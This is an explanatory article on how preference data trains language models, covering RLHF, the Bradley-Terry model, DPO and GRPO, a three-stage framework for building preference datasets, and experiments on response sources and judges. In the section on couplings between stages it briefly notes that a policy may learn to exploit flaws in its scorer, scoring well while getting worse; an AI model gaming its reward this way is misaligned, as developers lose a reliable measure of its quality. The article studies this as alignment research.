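# Preference data for language model alignment: generating responses, judging them, and turning judgements into training signals

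## How preference data trains a language model

Preference data consists of questions or instructions, each with two or more responses and a judgement of which response is better. AI developers train large language models on this data once the models can already produce fluent text. Much of what users notice in a chatbot, such as its tone, the layout of its answers and what it declines to do, comes from this later training. People made the first of these judgements, but language models now make many of them.

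A language model becomes fluent through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with scraps of web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, the same base model with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

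The further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good example responses, and training raises the probability of each response, token by token. After this step, the model answers in the expected form.

### Why imitation is not enough

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) gives several reasons not to rely on collecting better examples alone. The training objective treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same kind of error. It also pushes the model to imitate every example, including the poor ones. And a model that has only continued human text in training can produce worse text when it has to continue its own.

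Preference data is also practical to collect because judging a response is often easier than writing one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) considers tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but could not demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a nonhuman shape. A comparison also includes a response to avoid, which an example lacks.

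In early experiments, labellers favoured models trained on human comparisons over models trained only to imitate human writing. Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarising model with 1.3 billion parameters on comparisons, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on comparisons also wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the gap for the 6.7-billion-parameter models. Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that labellers preferred their preference-trained model, InstructGPT, to an SFT baseline about 73% of the time. Judges who share the tastes of the people behind the training data will favour the result, so the team also asked labellers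 who had produced none of that data. They preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labellers who had produced it.

Lambert recalls that after the release of ChatGPT, many companies doubted that they needed anything beyond instruction tuning (another name for SFT). He thinks later practice has shown they were wrong.

### The terms, and an example

A prompt, $x$, is whatever the user gives the model, and a response is written $y$. The policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the language model under training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is tiny, so in practice people work with its logarithm. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy, usually of the model after SFT. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one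 marked chosen ($y_c$) and the other rejected ($y_r$).

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?", and a developer has four candidate responses. Response A explains correctly and briefly that starch recrystallises faster at fridge temperatures. B gives the same explanation but buries it in three paragraphs about baking. C is short and correct but leaves out why temperature matters. D wrongly blames mould. A judge marks each response from 0 to 9, giving A 9, B 7, C 7 and D 3. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of controlled experiments on preference datasets, used the same scale, with language models as judges.

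### From judgements to rewards

Judges are inconsistent. The same person may prefer B to C on Monday and C to B on Tuesday, and two people may differ even about A and B. The usual way to handle this is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality, its reward $r$, and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

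$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the probabilities. Christiano and colleagues compare this model with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other.

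The judge's marks in the bread example are not rewards in this sense because, unlike a reward difference of 1, a one-point difference on the 0–9 scale doesn't correspond to a fixed win rate. Treating the marks as rewards would imply that A beats D in 99.8% of comparisons, which may or may not be true of actual judges.

Because the model gives each response a single reward value, it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. It also doesn't account for carelessness. As the difference in reward grows, the predicted error rate falls towards zero, but real raters still sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which limits the predicted probability that the higher-reward response is preferred to 0.95.

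### The objective: reward, minus a penalty for drifting

Given a reward for every response, one might train the policy simply to earn as much of it as possible. This goes wrong, because the available reward is only an estimate, fitted to a limited set of responses, and it can be badly off for text unlike anything in that set. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

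$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

Both averages are taken over prompts and the policy's responses to them. The average difference between the two logarithms is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets its weight. If a response has a reward of 2 and the policy now produces it 7.4 times as often as the reference model did, the two logarithms differ by the logarithm of 7.4, which is about 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is therefore 0.2, which leaves 1.8. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward estimate can be trusted, and makes the policy less likely to collapse onto a single way of answering.

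This objective has an exact solution, and much of what follows depends on it:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with reward. If the reference model produces A and B equally often and A's reward is higher by 1, then with $\beta = 1$ the best policy produces A 2.7 times as often as B. With $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. In either case the best policy can only produce responses that the reference model could already produce, since a probability of zero stays at zero.

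Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly, as it is a sum over every possible response. There are two main ways round this.

### A reward model, then reinforcement learning

The older route has two steps. First, developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each preference pair, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training on many thousands of pairs brings the order of the scores into line with the judges' preferences.

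In the second step, the policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected. For years the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. PPO uses another network, the critic, to estimate the expected score.

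This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is expensive, but once the reward model is trained, it can score any number of new responses. Ouyang and colleagues collected human rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then ran the reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They took the exact solution above and turned it round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

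$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\,\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\bigr]$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is still there, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward. When one reward is subtracted from another it drops out. What remains is a loss that needs only the policy, the reference model and the pairs:

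$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} \right)$$

Take A as the chosen response and D as the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Some steps later, the log-probability of A has risen from −60 to −58, and that of D has fallen from −50 to −53. The log-ratios are now 2 and −3, and multiplying their difference, 5, by $\beta$ gives 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, the loss is now $-\log 0.62$, or 0.47. The weight on this pair's update is one minus that probability, so it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38. Pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round get larger weights. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting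 the model can degenerate.

The calculation uses only the order of the judge's marks, 9 and 3, so the size of the 6-point margin does not affect the loss. The loss can also fall without A becoming more likely. If A's log-probability had fallen by 2 and D's by 7, the difference would still be 5 and the loss still 0.47. Lambert describes this as a common outcome in practice, with both probabilities dropping and the rejected response's dropping further. The pairs do not determine which other responses become more likely as a result.

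In theory, the two routes lead to the same policy, but only if the judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption and showed that, when chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently of each other, DPO's reward converges to the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency among the chosen responses and its frequency among the rejected ones. The make-up of the dataset therefore largely determines what DPO teaches, whatever the judges intended.

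The routes also differ in where their text comes from. Reinforcement learning scores responses that the policy has just generated, while ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs that may have come from other models. Lambert reads the comparisons as showing that reinforcement learning performs slightly better, and that DPO remains popular because it is much simpler to run. He adds that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

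Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps reinforcement learning but drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and raises or lowers the probability of each response according to how its score compares with the group's average. Dropping the critic saves considerable memory and computation, because the critic is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

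### Who wrote the responses, and who judged them

Before the method was applied to language models, Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. The "responses" were video clips, one or two seconds long, of the program's behavior during training. Contractors with no special expertise said which of two clips they preferred, taking three to five seconds per comparison. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

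Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries came from the model under training, earlier or simpler models, and the people who had written the posts. Hired labellers compared two summaries at a time and picked the better one. The published dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons.

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote the example responses for SFT, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. But the responses that the contractors compared now came from models. They ranked four to nine responses at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. ChatGPT followed later in 2022, and OpenAI described its training as the same method with small changes in how it collected the data.

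Language models also began to replace human judges. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model judged responses against a list of written principles. In UltraFeedback, a dataset from 2023, a pool of language models wrote the responses, and GPT-4, rather than people, scored each one. DPO came out the same year, and by using the two together, a small team could train on preferences without hiring labellers or running reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that most popular datasets for DPO and its relatives are now of the same kind as UltraFeedback.

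Preference training is now one stage among several. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, uses about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then a short round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This kind of reinforcement learning has since grown much faster than the other stages, but it can't replace preference data for qualities that a program can't check, such as whether a response is too long-winded.

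### Three stages

The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) divides the making of preference data into three stages. The first, response synthesis, produces the candidate answers. In the bread example, this means choosing which models will answer the question, what settings they will use, and how many answers to collect, here four. In the second stage, preference evaluation, a person, a language model or a program judges the answers, here giving them marks of 9, 7, 7 and 3. The third, preference instantiation, turns those marks into a form that a training algorithm can use, such as the four numbers themselves, a single pair with A chosen and D rejected, or the whole group with each response compared to the average.

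## The three stages, and how far they can be separated

Song defines a preference dataset by the process that produces it. The probability that this process yields a particular entry is a product of three parts:

$$\Pr(\text{entry}) = P(x)\,\cdot\,\mathcal{S}(\mathbf{y}\mid x)\,\cdot\,\mathcal{E}(\mathbf{s}\mid x,\mathbf{y})$$

Each entry is a triple: a prompt $x$ from a distribution of tasks $P$, candidate responses $\mathbf{y}=\{y_1,\dots,y_k\}$ from a synthesis strategy $\mathcal{S}$, and preference signals $\mathbf{s}$ from an evaluator $\mathcal{E}$. For the bread question, the triple is the question, responses A to D, and their marks of 9, 7, 7 and 3. Each part is a random draw, so a second run would produce different responses, and an inconsistent judge could give the same responses different marks.

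Preference instantiation has no symbol in the formula because it is applied to the completed triple. In the bread example, five of the six pairs are usable, since B and C tie. To train on the whole group, the developer would subtract the average mark, 6.5, from each mark, which leaves +2.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −3.5.

Each stage limits the next. If none of the four responses mentions that bread keeps well in the freezer, no judge can reward that advice. If the judge gives B and C the same mark, the training data can't show which was better, whatever its format. And if the developer keeps only the pair of A and D, the training algorithm gets no information about B and C.

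### Pipelines, filters and losses

Designing this process differs from filtering a finished dataset, which is what most earlier work on data quality did. A filter can remove the pair of A and D, but it can't add a response that no model generated. Designing the process also differs from choosing a loss, which can change how much a pair moves the policy but not the pair's two texts or the verdict on them.

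Song doesn't keep the second distinction very strictly. The survey discusses losses under instantiation, including IPO, which replaces DPO's unbounded objective with a bounded one, and SimPO, which needs no reference model. But Song's table classifies 41 methods by their choices at each stage, and DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO have identical entries in every column, because the categories describe the data a method takes and these four differ only in how they use it. It is clearer to use "instantiation" for the form of the data (scores, pairs or groups) and to treat the loss as a separate choice.

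### The argument for separate design

If the stages are separable, a developer can look for the best response source, the best judge and the best training format in separate experiments, then combine the winners. With five options at each stage, that takes about 15 training runs, against 125 for every combination. The argument needs three premises:

1. A developer can vary one stage while holding the others fixed.
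2. Each stage has its own effect on the trained model.
3. The effects add up, so that a better judge brings the same gain whichever models wrote the responses.

The argument doesn't strictly need the effects to add up. The gain from a better judge can vary with the response source, as long as the same judge is best for every source.

Holding the other stages fixed is also difficult when a developer changes the responses. A new judge can be tested on the same responses, but new responses need new judgements, so only the judge and its instructions can stay the same. If the judge is less accurate on the new text, the experiment has changed both the responses and the accuracy of the judgements.

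### What AIR measured

AIR, by He and colleagues, is the most direct test of these premises. It started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters and drew responses from a pool of 17 open models, which included the starting model and ranged up to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt received eight responses, four from the starting model and four from others. Llama 3.1 70B scored them in the main experiments. Every run used standard DPO with the same settings, so differences in the results should come from the data.

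After testing design choices one at a time, they added the winning choices in sequence, with 14,000 pairs at each step. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks, on a 100-point scale.

| Training data | Average | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 34.03 | |
| Ordinary preference data | 40.37 | 6.34 |
| Judge marks one response at a time, not two together | 42.15 | 1.78 |
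| Also: margins of 2 or 3 points | 42.60 | 0.45 |
| Also: high-scoring responses | 43.96 | 1.36 |
| Also: pairs combine the starting model's responses with other models' | 44.61 | 0.65 |
| Also: prompts with low score variance | 45.68 | 1.07 |

The five refinements together added 5.31 points, less than the 6.34 that ordinary preference data had already added. About 85% of the 5.31 comes from three benchmarks graded by a GPT-4 model. On the other two, which rely mainly on checkable answers, scores rose by 1.6 and 2.3 points. So the refinements mostly improved the qualities that earn high scores from a language model judge.

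The table also covers only part of the pipeline. Of the five refinements, only the change in how the judge marks responses alters the evaluation. The other four select prompts or pairs from material that models have already written and marked, so they are closer to filtering. The pool of 17 models and the use of DPO stay the same throughout. AIR therefore supports the premise that judging and selection have separate effects, but does not test it for the training format.

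### What a stepwise table leaves out

The steady rise in the table can't show that each component contributes independently, although He and colleagues take it as confirmation. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the gains would sum to the total whether or not the components interacted.

Suppose a model scores 40 on ordinary data, 42 after a developer adds rule P, and 43 with rule Q added as well. If Q alone would have given 41, the two effects add up. If Q alone would have given 43, P adds nothing once Q is in place. If Q alone would have given 39, Q lowers the score unless P is also used. All three cases produce the same stepwise table, and only a run with Q alone would distinguish them. Testing every combination of AIR's five refinements (a full factorial design) would take 32 runs, and AIR's table includes six of them.

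The variance and margin rules are likely to overlap. He and colleagues counted a prompt as low-variance if the marks of five sampled responses had a variance of 1.5 or less. If two of the five marks differ by 4 points, the variance is at least 1.6, even when the other three marks are halfway between them. The variance rule therefore excludes margins of 4 or more among those five responses, and so does the margin rule. If the rules had been applied in a different order, they might have received quite different shares of the credit.

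Another AIR experiment shows directly that the effect of mixing response sources depends on which source supplies the chosen response. In both runs, half the responses came from the starting model and half from other models. The trained model averaged 29.39 on three benchmarks when either source could supply the chosen response, but 15.88 when the chosen response always came from another model and the rejected one always from the starting model. The starting model averaged 16.87 without any preference training. A description of the sources alone would therefore not have revealed the problem.

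He and colleagues repeated the experiments with a second judge, Qwen2.5 72B, and with a second set of prompts, and report that their main findings held. This is decent evidence for the weaker condition, that the best option stays the best, at least across those two changes. The order among the losing ways of prompting the judge did change. They did not try another starting model or training algorithm, and left interactions between components to future work.

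Changing the language model being trained can reverse the ranking of judges. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports reinforcement learning experiments with Pythia and Llama 3.2 language models and reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. Different language models reached the highest true reward with different reward models. A more accurate reward model could also produce worse results within a given training budget if it scored the language model's responses too close together. For the same reason, even training on the true reward could produce worse results than training on an approximation of it.

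For example, suppose one reward model gives four responses 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9, and another gives them 9, 7, 7 and 5. The order is the same, but the best response is 0.1 above average with the first model and 2 above average with the second, so the second produces a much larger policy update. The spread depends on which responses the policy tends to write, so the best judge can change with the policy. DPO would treat both sets of scores identically because it uses only the order, so a judge's value can also depend on the training format.

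One of Song's design principles is that the judge's reliability sets the upper limit on alignment quality. That may hold when training has no time limit, but the most accurate judge isn't necessarily the best choice for developers with limited budgets.

### Where the prompts belong

Song's formula takes a distribution of prompts as given. AIR's three components are annotations, instructions (prompts) and response pairs, so the two divide the process at different points.

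| Decision | Song | AIR |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompts to use | Given in advance | Instructions |
| Which models respond | Synthesis | Response pairs |
| Who judges, and how | Evaluation | Annotations |
| Which marked responses to pair | Synthesis | Response pairs |
| Scores, pairs or groups | Instantiation | Pairs throughout |

AIR's results suggest that leaving prompts out is a real omission. AIR divides prompts into three groups by the variance of the five marks: up to 1.5, between 1.5 and 3, and above 3. Training on the low-variance group gave the best results, with its largest advantages on two benchmarks of open-ended instructions, 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on ArenaHard. Low-variance prompts also beat prompts that two language models had rated excellent for clarity, specificity and coherence, by 2.2 points on average. When Qwen2.5 marked the responses instead, the low-variance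 group again came first on every benchmark except the Eurus suite of mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks. Prompts with several turns of conversation helped only on the second turn of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark.

He and colleagues suggest that low-variance prompts force the model to learn fine distinctions instead of obvious errors. This is plausible, though they did not test it separately. The variance also depends on the responses as well as the prompt. In the bread example, the marks 9, 7, 7 and 3 have a variance of 4.75, which would put the question in the high-variance group. Without response D, the variance is 0.9 and the same question counts as low-variance. AIR's pool included one model, Phi-3-mini, whose responses averaged 3.6 when most others averaged between 6 and 7. Some of the benefit credited to good prompts may therefore come from avoiding prompts on which a weak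 model failed badly. Measuring the variance requires responses and a judge, so prompts can be chosen this way only after synthesis and evaluation.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, do include prompts, and divide the process into prompts, responses and preferences. They use the division to decide where a training method should expect errors. More data reduces uncertainty about the prompts and responses, they argue, but people go on disagreeing with each other and with themselves however much data a developer collects. Their method therefore guards only against errors in the preferences. If a judge's estimated probability of preferring one response is $q$, the method considers every probability $p$ for which

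$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho$$

and trains on the one that is worst for the current policy. With $q=0.7$ and $\rho=0.1$, that means any value from about 0.56 to 0.84.

Separating the stages is useful here, because guarding against unlikely prompts and responses as well would make training needlessly cautious. But the separation has limits in the same work's task, where the judgements are noisy because of the form the responses take. The responses are scoring rules for deciding which mothers should receive calls from a health programme in India, and a judge has to work out what allocation each rule would lead to. More data of the same kind would not make this easier, but responses that spelled out the resulting allocation might.

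### Cases that cross the boundaries

Selection by margin is the clearest misfit in Song's scheme. Song puts it under synthesis, but a margin is the difference between two marks, and in the formula the marks come after the responses. A developer who samples ten responses, has them marked and keeps the pair with a suitable gap has already finished the evaluation. Margin selection therefore fits more naturally under instantiation, where a developer decides which judgements to pass on. Selection by the policy's own uncertainty can happen before anyone judges the responses and can be used to choose which ones to send to a judge, a difference in timing that the shared name "selection" hides.

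In critique and revision, a model writes a response, criticises it against written principles and rewrites it. Constitutional AI works this way, and Song classes it under evaluation. But the criticism also shapes the next response, so changing the judge changes the text. Comparing two judges on the same final responses therefore requires stopping the loop. The stages are even harder to separate in self-rewarding language models, where one model both writes and judges the responses. Each round of training changes the writer and the judge together, so one can no longer be varied while the other stays fixed.

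Reinforcement learning with automatic checkers need not produce a stored dataset that can be filtered or handed to another team. The policy writes a group of solutions to a mathematics problem, a program checks the answers, the algorithm updates the policy, and the solutions can then be discarded. All three stages repeat throughout training, but the synthesis strategy $\mathcal{S}$ is now the policy itself, so it changes with every update. The formula therefore describes only one moment of the run, and needs a time index to describe all of it.

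### Three couplings

In the survey, Song describes three ways in which the stages constrain each other, and argues that developers should design them together. Song bases these arguments on existing methods but ran no experiments to compare them, and considers a unified comparison inherently difficult because results depend so heavily on the models, datasets and evaluation methods.

**Synthesis limits evaluation.** Even a perfect judge can't find a useful difference among responses that are all alike, and comparing an excellent response with nonsense provides little information. For example, if an automatic checker scores groups of four solutions and the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all four are correct. Every score then equals the group's average, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. If the policy solves the problem half the time, the chance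 that all four get the same score is only 12.5%. Judges may also be less reliable on text unlike the text used to calibrate them.

Song adds that pairs with negligible differences in quality give a weak training signal, but this needs correcting for DPO. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, 0.5, whatever the judge's margin. A close pair of differently worded responses can therefore change the policy as much as a pair with a clear winner, and is more likely to change it in the wrong direction. Such pairs are therefore likely to add noise, which needs a different remedy from a weak signal.

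**Evaluation limits instantiation.** One verdict on a whole answer doesn't show which step was wrong, so it can't supply the judgements needed by a method that trains on individual steps. Instantiation can also discard detail that the evaluation recorded. Suppose one response scores 9 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, and another scores 6 for both. Both average 6, so a developer who passes on only the average loses the trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

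This limit is less rigid than it sounds. Song notes that Math-Shepherd, a method for mathematics problems, estimates the quality of individual steps by sampling. It can judge a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer, so extra synthesis makes up for coarse evaluation. The form of the judgement also need not match the form of the training data. In AIR, the judge did better scoring responses one at a time than in pairs, although DPO trains on pairs.

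**Instantiation changes later synthesis.** This happens only when the trained policy writes the next round of responses. Song worries that methods such as DPO can quickly narrow the range of what a policy writes, leaving later rounds with little to compare. The exact solution to the standard objective shows how strong this effect could be. If the reference model produces only two responses, equally often, and their rewards differ by 1, then with $\beta=1$, four samples from the optimal policy include both responses 71% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, only about one group of four in 5,500 includes both. Real training stops well short of the exact solution, so these figures describe an extreme case. Song also warns that a policy may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. Later responses then score well while getting worse, and the developer has to recalibrate or replace the judge between rounds.

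## Where candidate responses come from

A developer who needs candidate responses has to decide which model will write them, and when. A response is on-policy if the model under training wrote it, and off-policy if another model or a person did. It is online if its author wrote it while training was under way, and offline if it already existed when training began. Researchers often use "online" and "on-policy" as if they meant the same thing, but all four combinations are possible:

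| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| **On-policy** | The SFT model writes four answers to each prompt, a judge marks them, and DPO training then starts | In PPO or GRPO, the policy writes new answers after every update |
| **Off-policy** | In UltraFeedback, a pool of other models wrote the answers in advance | During training, a stronger model answers each question that the policy has just got wrong |

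The terms blur because PPO and DPO, the two methods that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares, usually differ in both respects.

Responses that the SFT model wrote before training are a borderline case. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) counts them as on-policy, but notes that reinforcement learning researchers usually reserve the term for the current policy's output. The current policy moves further from the SFT model as training goes on. In the earlier DPO example, the log-probability of response D fell from −50 to −53, so the policy became about 20 times less likely to write it. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that read images, calls a response on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, regardless of who wrote it. By that test, the one-word answer "Paris" may well be on-policy even if a person typed it.

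### What training can promote

The rule that no judge can reward a missing response has a counterpart in training, which Pan and colleagues proved for DPO as their Theorem 4.1. If response $y$ to prompt $x$ has no chance of appearing in the preference data, a training step leaves its probability unchanged:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) = \pi_t(y\mid x)$$

The proof treats the log-ratio of each response as a separate number that training can adjust. The DPO loss contains only the log-ratios of responses in the data, so changing any other log-ratio doesn't affect the loss. A companion result shows that a response in the data becomes more likely if it wins more often there than the policy's log-ratios imply. For example, if response A wins 90% of its comparisons and the log-ratios imply 62%, A becomes more likely.

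This is an idealisation even for a model that stores a separate number for each response, because probabilities must add up to one. Suppose A and D each start with a probability of 10%, and responses outside the data share the other 80%. An update multiplies A's weight by 2.7 and divides D's by 2.7. After rescaling, A has about 25%, D has 3% and the unseen responses have 72%. The probability of each unseen response has fallen by about a tenth, and only the ratios between these probabilities are unchanged.

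A neural network departs much further from the theorem, because the same parameters determine the probability of every token in every response. For example, an answer E might open with the same 20 tokens as A but then recommend the freezer. If training raises the total log-probability of those 20 tokens by 1.5 and doesn't change the probabilities of E's other tokens, E becomes about 4.5 times as likely, even though no judge has seen it.

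Preference training depends on this spillover. The theorem covers combinations of a prompt and a response, so if it held literally, DPO could not change a model's answers to any new prompt. But in Pan and colleagues' own experiments, training on UltraFeedback raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of Tülu 3's SFT version from 12.7 to as much as 36.5. This score is a length-corrected win rate against a reference model, with a language model as judge. Li and Khashabi describe the hope that training on a few pairs where the factual answer beats the invented one will make the policy favour factual answers in general. But the spillover can also go wrong. When DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which is common, the lost probability has to go to other responses, including ones that nobody has judged.

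The coverage argument is more convincing for kinds of response than for exact texts. Suppose the policy recommends the freezer in 2% of its answers. Four samples will include that advice only 8% of the time, and 64 samples will still miss it about a quarter of the time. The basic case for off-policy data is that a stronger model may give the advice much more often. If it does so in half its answers, four samples from that model will include the advice 94% of the time.

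Zhang and colleagues argue the opposite, because the best policy can't produce a response that the reference model never would. They add that DPO barely learns from such responses, because as the chosen response's reference probability approaches zero, its log-ratio goes to infinity and drives the pair's weight to zero. This second argument doesn't hold at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of 0.5, however rare its responses.

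A milder version of the problem could appear later. If the log-probability of a chosen response rises from −200 to −170 while that of the rejected one stays the same, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the pair's weight drops to 0.05. The pair now barely affects training, even though the policy is still extremely unlikely to write the chosen response.

### The first comparisons

In 2023 and 2024, researchers often compared online with offline data by comparing PPO, trained on online data, with DPO, trained on offline data. Li and Khashabi cite conflicting results, with PPO clearly better in some studies and little different in others, and object that such comparisons change the algorithm along with the data. Theorists also studied which responses a dataset must cover and how quickly training converges. This work produced HyPO, which applies DPO to off-policy pairs but uses samples from the current policy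 to keep that policy close to the reference model.

*3D-Properties* (2024) reports a cleaner test that kept DPO fixed and changed only the pairs. The policy wrote eight candidates for each training problem in MATH, a mathematics dataset. Training was most stable and most successful when both responses in a pair were on-policy. Tang and colleagues (2024) also found that on-policy data worked better, but Li and Khashabi observe that its advantage was smallest on general chat prompts.

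### Weak models, strong models and different tasks

*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a counterexample to many researchers' assumption that on-policy data is better. Mistral-Base improved much more when trained on responses from Qwen2.5-72B, a far stronger model, than when trained on its own. On-policy data still worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been instruction-tuned.

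*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same split. Its off-policy pairs used UltraFeedback's responses, and the preference model PairRM judged all the pairs. The scores are for AlpacaEval 2 after one round of DPO.

| Model | Before DPO | Off-policy data | On-policy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
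| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

On-policy data improved Llama-3 three times as much as off-policy data did, but it improved Zephyr less than half as much. After a first round of off-policy data, however, a second round improved Zephyr by 12.5 points with on-policy data and only 3.0 with more off-policy data. Zephyr reached 33.3 when off-policy data came before on-policy data, and 22.2 in the reverse order.

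Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak policy first needs varied responses to learn what the judge prefers, and later benefits more from high-quality ones. To test this, they used Llama-3 to generate a third dataset for Zephyr. It was off-policy, like UltraFeedback, but its responses were better and less varied. It added 5.4 points in the first round, against 12.7 for UltraFeedback, and 8.6 in the second, against 3.0. Zephyr wrote neither dataset, so authorship alone can't explain the reversal. The results fit the two-stage account, but the test used only one policy, and the datasets may differ in other ways.

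They also offer a rule for choosing. A judge compares the policy's responses with the off-policy ones for the same prompts, and if the policy loses more than half the comparisons, the developer uses the off-policy data. Llama-3 won 62% of its comparisons, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%, so the rule selects off-policy data for Zephyr and Phi-2 but not for Llama-3, which matches the table. The formula printed beside these results gives the share of comparisons lost, but only the share won fits the algorithm and the outcomes. The rule also correctly favoured off-policy data for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. It failed for Zephyr after a first round of on-policy data, when Zephyr won 58% of its comparisons but off-policy data still helped it more.

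The training loss matters as well. After one round of training on off-policy data and then one on on-policy data, Llama-3 scored 40.6 with DPO. With SLiC-HF, an alternative to DPO, it scored 12.7, far below its starting score.

Which source works better also depends on the kind of task. Li and Khashabi trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each source and broke down its AlpacaEval 2 results by type of prompt. On-policy data did better on mathematics by 5.7 points and on coding by 7.0, while off-policy data did better on creative writing by 2.9 and on personal recommendations by 3.3. Response length did not explain the pattern. These scores are a language model's judgements on part of one benchmark, so even the mathematics score is not a count of correct answers. The mathematics result does agree with the MATH result in *3D-Properties*.

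### Mixing the two sources

Across all prompts, on-policy and off-policy data performed almost equally well in Li and Khashabi's experiments, and a mixture beat both. For the mixture, they drew each response from either source with equal probability and kept the number of pairs the same. When training started from the SFT version of Tülu 3, AlpacaEval 2 scores were 14.2 with off-policy data, 15.2 with on-policy data and 20.6 with the mixture. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they were 27.9, 27.3 and 29.4. An equal split did better than the other proportions they tried. Keeping only the 40% of off-policy pairs with the highest rewards improved the mixture further.

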